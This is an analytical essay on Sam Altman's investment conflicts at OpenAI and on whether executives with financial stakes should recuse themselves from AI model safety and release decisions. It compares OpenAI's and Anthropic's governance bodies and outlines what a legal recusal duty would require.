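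Altman had much more to gain from the existence of a deal with Reddit than from a high price. OpenAI agreed to pay about $200 million. If it overpaid by a tenth, Altman's 7.6 percent share of the extra $20 million would be about $1.5 million. When the companies announced the deal, his stake rose by $69 million. A board that checked only whether the terms were fair would therefore have missed most of the conflict. The same is true of Helion, because a right to buy electricity may cost OpenAI little and still make Helion far more attractive to investors.

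Musk's lawyer also asked Altman about OpenAI's computing deal with Cerebras. News reports of the testimony do not identify who proposed or negotiated the deal. Altman's stake in Cerebras was such a small part of his fortune that it probably would not count as a material interest, so he may not have needed to step aside.

### OpenAI's defence and the verdict

Altman's defence was that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself from transactions as appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, supported him in court, praising his openness about his other companies and stressing that Altman had recused himself from the Helion discussions, as The Decoder reported. Helion's spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal. Taylor also gave the *Journal* a statement calling Altman "uniquely qualified" to lead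 OpenAI, which is a judgement of his leadership rather than the conflicts.

The defence is serious because Altman and Taylor described something close to what Delaware law calls for, which is informed directors and a disinterested vote. OpenAI's refusal to invest in Helion is better evidence than either man's testimony, because the company turned down its chief executive on a deal that was very important to his fortune. Outsiders lack the records, above all minutes showing what the directors knew and who was present. Taylor was also not yet on the board when Altman made his request in late 2022.

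The court did not decide whether Altman had engaged in self-dealing or whether his recusals were adequate, because Musk's case ended on the time limit for suing. Musk had sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, seeking $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. On 18 May 2026 the jury found in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

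### What recusal leaves out

A chief executive who stays out of a vote still influences what the board votes on. Directors mostly consider the proposals that management brings them, and may never hear about a supplier that management did not pursue. Altman testified that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went into securing energy and computing power, and for years he did this while chairing Helion, an energy company. If he recused himself only from decisions about Helion, he could still decide how hard OpenAI looked for power elsewhere, and a large contract with one of Helion's rivals could also affect his stake.

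Some conflicts never reach the board. Jin and Clark reported that Altman asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to join a Helion funding round while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. OpenAI was not a party to the Helion round, so its directors had nothing to vote on, but SoftBank had an obvious reason to please Altman because it was negotiating with him.

An executive who steps aside also hands the work to subordinates, who know what their boss owns and whose pay the boss will still set after the deal closes. At OpenAI, the most senior substitute for Altman would be Greg Brockman, the company's president, but according to the House Oversight Committee, he holds stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund.

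A board can reduce this problem by having negotiators report to its audit committee, or by hiring outsiders. Outsiders need vetting too. The bank that advised Whole Earth's committee had coordinated a $550 million share offering for another of the father's companies a month before it began talks with the board.

The directors may feel some loyalty to the executive too. Altman testified that he returned in 2023 on condition that the old board leave and that a new one "would work with me". Under Delaware's amended section 144, being chosen by an interested person does not by itself show that a director is conflicted. The rule is reasonable, since someone has to choose directors, but outsiders may still doubt that a board formed on that condition would often refuse Altman.

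Recusal gets harder as an executive's holdings multiply. In 2024 the *Journal* reported in *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich* that Altman and his venture funds had invested in more than 400 companies, by his own estimate. According to *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the *Journal* identified more than 80 in June 2026, and at least ten companies in which he was heavily invested had deals with OpenAI or were in talks with it. The totals probably differ because the larger one includes investments he has since sold.

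An audit committee could check every new supplier against Altman's 80 or more holdings, though the work would be tedious. Recusal is harder because many of his important holdings are in fields OpenAI buys from. If he stepped aside from every decision that affected them, OpenAI would make some of its largest purchases without its chief executive's involvement.

### Divestment and blind trusts

Selling the shares would remove the conflict at every stage, including those a board can't observe. Jin and Clark noted that public companies' boards typically bar top executives from taking significant stakes in outside ventures and pay them generously, partly in the company's own shares. OpenAI has done neither with Altman, who received a salary of $66,000 in 2024 and has no direct equity. If the board asked him to give up his outside investments, it would probably have to offer something in return.

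The sale could be expensive. Shares in private companies have few buyers, and the company often has to consent to a transfer. A rushed sale by one of Helion's largest investors could lower the share price for everyone and make it harder for Helion to raise money. Altman would also owe tax on his gains. He has pledged startup shares as collateral for a credit line from JPMorgan, so he might have to repay the bank or offer it other security before selling.

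The timing of a stake's sale also matters. Altman had sold his Reddit stake by the end of 2025, but the OpenAI deal that Musk's lawyer asked about dated from May 2024. The sale removed any conflict over later dealings with Reddit but came too late for that deal.

A blind trust is a milder remedy. The owner hands the investments to an independent trustee, who buys and sells without telling the owner what the trust holds. This can work well for listed shares, because a trustee can replace them quickly and the owner soon no longer knows which companies to favour. It would do little for Altman's stake of about a third in Helion, because the trustee could not easily sell it and Altman would know the trust still held it. He would also lose his say over when to sell and have to pay the trustee.

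OpenAI could instead require Altman to sell only the stakes that are both large relative to his fortune and in companies likely to do business with OpenAI, starting with Helion, and forbid him to buy new ones like them. He could keep the hundreds of small investments that are unlikely to sway him, and the audit committee would have far fewer holdings to check.

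## Whether recusal can be extended to safety decisions

In 2024 Warren and Trahan suggested that Sam Altman's outside investments might encourage him to release products before they were safe. If they were right, keeping him out of supplier deals would not be enough. He would also have to stay out of safety decisions, which are decisions to test, delay, restrict or release a model because of the harm it could do. The argument for that seems to need four premises:

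1. An executive's outside holdings gain value when the laboratory releases models sooner.
2. The prospect of that gain can sway the executive's judgement about safety.
3. Recusal would remove the influence.
4. Whoever decides instead would decide at least as well.

### How a release affects an outside holding

A supplier deal can enrich an executive directly, as when the Reddit announcement added $69 million to the value of Altman's stake.

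A model release usually has a much weaker effect on an executive's outside holdings. Stripe, in which Altman's shares were worth $633 million at the end of 2025, handles payments for ChatGPT subscriptions, so it earns a little more when OpenAI signs up more customers. If releasing a model three months early brought in an extra $1 billion of subscriptions and Stripe kept 3 percent, Stripe would receive $30 million. Altman owns less than 1 percent of Stripe, so his share would be under $300,000, less than 0.05 percent of the value of his stake. Helion, his largest known holding among OpenAI's partners, had sold OpenAI no electricity by May 2026, so it would have lost no sales if OpenAI had held a model back.

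Faster releases could still plausibly help Altman's holdings over several years, because a faster-growing OpenAI could sign larger contracts and investors might become more interested in its partners. But this gives him a reason to want OpenAI to succeed more than a reason to skip a particular test, and a serious accident would hurt the same holdings. A release could also hurt some of them. Lattice, for example, sells staff management software, and a better model might help its customers do without that software.

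The link is much closer when a holding's value depends on one particular release, as with a stake in a startup whose main product needs an unreleased model. A board could identify such cases fairly easily and keep the executive out of those decisions.

### The criminal ban for federal officials

American law on government officials draws a similar line between direct and remote gains. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for federal officials to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter in which they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or an organisation they serve as a director or employee count too. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the official acted wilfully.

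The ban applies only if the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest. The government's ethics regulations require a close causal link, not a chain of speculative events. By this standard, an official with Altman's holdings could not negotiate with Helion but could probably approve a model, because any gain to Helion would be too remote. An official who owned shares in OpenAI would have to stay out of the approval, since a major release directly affects the company's value.

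An agency can waive the ban in advance if an official's interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. It can also grant a waiver to an advisory committee member if the need for that person's expertise outweighs the potential conflict. Officials who instead sell a holding to comply can apply to defer the capital gains tax, but Congress does not offer this relief to AI executives.

Section 208 does not cover the President or Vice President. The usual explanation is that their duties are so broad that recusal would stop them from doing the job. An AI lab's chief executive who had to stay out of every safety decision would face a similar problem on a smaller scale.

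### Evidence that stakes sway judgement

No published source appears to document a safety decision that an outside investment changed. The 2024 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office gives no example. Such a case would be hard to prove because competition and the need for revenue would give OpenAI reasons to release quickly even if Altman had no outside investments. Investigators would need records showing, for example, that he overruled a recommended delay when a company he had invested in needed the launch.

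Better evidence about stakes and expert judgement comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose advisory committees of outside experts vote on whether it should approve a drug. Section 208 covers their members, so an expert with a stake in the drug's maker generally needs a waiver to take part. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004 in a 2006 study in the medical journal *JAMA*. At least one participant disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, but only 1 percent of members recused themselves. Excluding conflicted members' votes would usually have made the margin less favourable to the drug, but it would not have flipped any majority.

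In a 2014 *Milbank Quarterly* paper, Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed FDA advisory committee votes from 1997 to 2011. Compared with members who had no financial ties, members whose only ties were to the drug's maker had about one and a half times the odds of voting for the drug. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. These are correlations, and companies may recruit advisers who already like their drugs.

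The same degree of bias could do more damage in a chief executive who decides alone than in a member of an FDA committee, whom unconflicted colleagues can outvote. But both studies mostly concern ties to a company with a direct interest in the vote, so they are better evidence about executives who own shares in OpenAI than about an executive who owns shares in Helion.

### Equity in the laboratory

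Altman reportedly holds no direct equity in OpenAI, and he has denied rumours that he would receive 7 percent of the restructured company, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has a stake worth nearly $30 billion, about eighteen times the value of Altman's stake in Helion. If an early release raised OpenAI's value by 1 percent, Brockman would gain about $300 million, more than four times what Altman gained from the Reddit announcement.

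Anthropic's seven founders have comparable stakes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each owns about 240 million shares. That is roughly 1.4 percent of the company, which would be worth about $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. That is still a large interest, and a founder may also care how much money the chosen charities receive.

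A rule that covered only outside investments would therefore apply to Altman but not to Brockman or Anthropic's founders. However, a rule that covered equity in the executive's own laboratory could exclude nearly all senior staff, who often understand the models best, because AI laboratories pay them largely in shares.

OpenAI once had a limited recusal rule that could have applied to safety decisions. When it created its for-profit arm in 2019, it allowed only a minority of directors to hold stakes in the arm at any one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the nonprofit's mission might conflict, which would seem to include whether to delay a profitable but dangerous model. The rule covered board votes but not management, so a director with a stake could be barred from voting on a launch and still run it as an executive.

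Equity may also make executives more careful. A dangerous release could bring lawsuits and drive away customers, and founders who cannot sell their shares quickly would bear much of the lost value. This argument is good for harms that fall on the company but weaker for catastrophes, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If a release would raise a company's value by 2 percent but carried a 1 percent chance of a disaster that made the shares worthless, shareholders would still come out about 1 percent ahead on average, whether the disaster cost everyone else $1 billion or $10 trillion.

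### Who would decide instead

Recusal is simplest when a decision is made at a definite time, but safety decisions often aren't. Months before a launch, executives set the date, divide computing power between testing and other work, and choose who leads the safety teams. An executive who sat out only the final approval would already have made many of the choices that determine what safety testing the substitute can rely on.

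The choice of substitute can also make the conflict worse. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). If Altman stepped aside because of his outside holdings and Brockman took over, the decision would pass from someone with no direct equity in OpenAI to someone with nearly $30 billion of it.

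People without any stake can fail for other reasons. The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue that independent guardians of a company's mission may end up harming it (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). In one of their cases, the independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's announced in 2021 that they would not renew its Israeli licence. The parent company, Unilever, overrode them the next year and gave the licensee permanent rights. In the other, a staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023 brought Altman back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

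These two cases suggest that people without a financial stake still depend on people who have one. OpenAI's staff could defeat its board because the company could not run without them, and many of them owned equity in it. But two cases are not many, and dismissing a chief executive is far more disruptive than delaying a model.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI already has a committee that could take over safety decisions from a conflicted executive. It created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, after the committee's 90-day review of OpenAI's safety practices, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI described the change as a move to independent oversight and did not mention Altman's investments. As chief executive, Altman could still approve releases, which the committee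 oversees.

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

The memorandum also comes close to a conflict rule for safety decisions. When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission and disregard "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" (quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*). *Not for Private Gain* (2026), by the campaigners behind the 2025 open letter, calls this duty the most important of the 20 concessions that the two attorneys general won from OpenAI. Read literally, "any other interest" would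 include a director's shares in Helion.

But this clause restricts what directors may consider. Unlike a recusal rule, it does not stop a director with a large stake from voting, and outsiders cannot tell whether the stake affected the vote. It is also unclear whether the clause binds Altman when he approves a model as chief executive rather than as a director.

The committee is only partly separate from the business. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit had one year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the committee's chair, did not serve on the company's board. Kolter is one, and the other appears to be Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. Christiano observes the company's board without a vote. Many of the remaining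 directors serve on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Even directors who hold no shares oversee a charity that owns about 26 percent of OpenAI. At a valuation of $1 trillion, that stake would be worth about $260 billion, so the charity has much to gain from successful releases.

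The committee can halt a release whether or not Altman recuses himself, but Stokel-Walker points out that having the right to intervene doesn't mean the committee will use it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's arrangement separates oversight from financial interest more, but its overseers are also further from the release decision. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five "financially disinterested" members, who hold no equity in the company and choose four of its seven directors. The directors supervise the executives, who run the company.

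The trustees can do little beyond choosing directors. Under Anthropic's 2026 registration statement, the trust's special share carries no other vote on matters put to stockholders generally. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on those matters, including the election of the other three directors. Under the statement, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

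The trustees' power over the board is also limited. In the original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). After reading the 2026 filing, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They have a great deal of money in Anthropic's shares, while the trustees have none. Fried told Gioino that the investors' power to end the trust was useful because it would stop trustees from going too far, but it could also stop them from insisting on an expensive delay.

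Stokel-Walker reports that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic gave such decisions to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its responsible scaling officer, then Jared Kaplan. Both men are founders, so both had large stakes in the company.

Before the public offering, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation contained a small recusal rule. The chief executive could break a tied board vote unless he had a conflict of interest in it, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Presumably owning Anthropic shares did not count as a conflict, or Amodei could almost never have broken a tie. The company also had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This notice would give the trustees time to act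 through their directors.

Choosing financially independent overseers can mean giving up expertise. The four current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis and a former White House official. They may be excellent at questioning management, but they would probably have to rely on Anthropic's staff, who own shares, to judge how dangerous a model was.

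### What a legal duty would have to specify

Nobody in the dispute over Altman's investments appears to have published a bill or detailed proposal for a legal duty to recuse from safety decisions. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not restrict who may approve a release. The closest existing rules are OpenAI's 2019 limit on directors' votes and its 2025 commitments, which apply only to OpenAI. Anyone drafting a general duty would have to settle at least five questions.

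| Matter | A workable choice | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Persons covered | Anyone who can approve a release or overrule safety staff | Their subordinates may still do what they want |
| Interests covered | Holdings that depend on a particular release, and large stakes in the laboratory | Most founders and senior staff have large stakes |
| Decisions covered | Approving a model, rejecting a recommended delay, cutting planned tests | Many earlier choices also affect safety |
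| Substitute decider | A committee without equity, with technical staff whom management cannot dismiss | Few experts are both independent and well informed |
| Enforcement | Written records that a regulator can inspect, with penalties for violations | A regulator may struggle to judge a technical decision |

Lawmakers would have to define carefully which decisions the duty covers, because a company could avoid a loosely worded duty by calling a launch date a commercial decision. OpenAI's articles of incorporation, for example, give its nonprofit sole authority over "safety and security decisions" but do not define the phrase, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026).

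The duty could be narrower than full recusal. Executives' stakes mostly tempt them to release models too early, so the law could let them delay a model on their own but forbid them to overrule a delay that safety staff recommended. If they disagreed with the delay, a committee whose members own no equity would decide. Executives with shares could still explain the model and argue for its release, so the company would not lose their expertise. But safety staff also own shares and report to the executives, so they may recommend too few delays.

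Enforcement would also need someone outside the company. Shareholders can sue directors for disloyalty, but they have little reason to complain about a risky release that raises the share price. OpenAI answers to state attorneys general because a charity controls it, and California's attorney general is investigating the company, according to Aguilar and Bracy. No charity controls Anthropic, so a duty that covered both companies would need a regulator with authority over AI developers in general.
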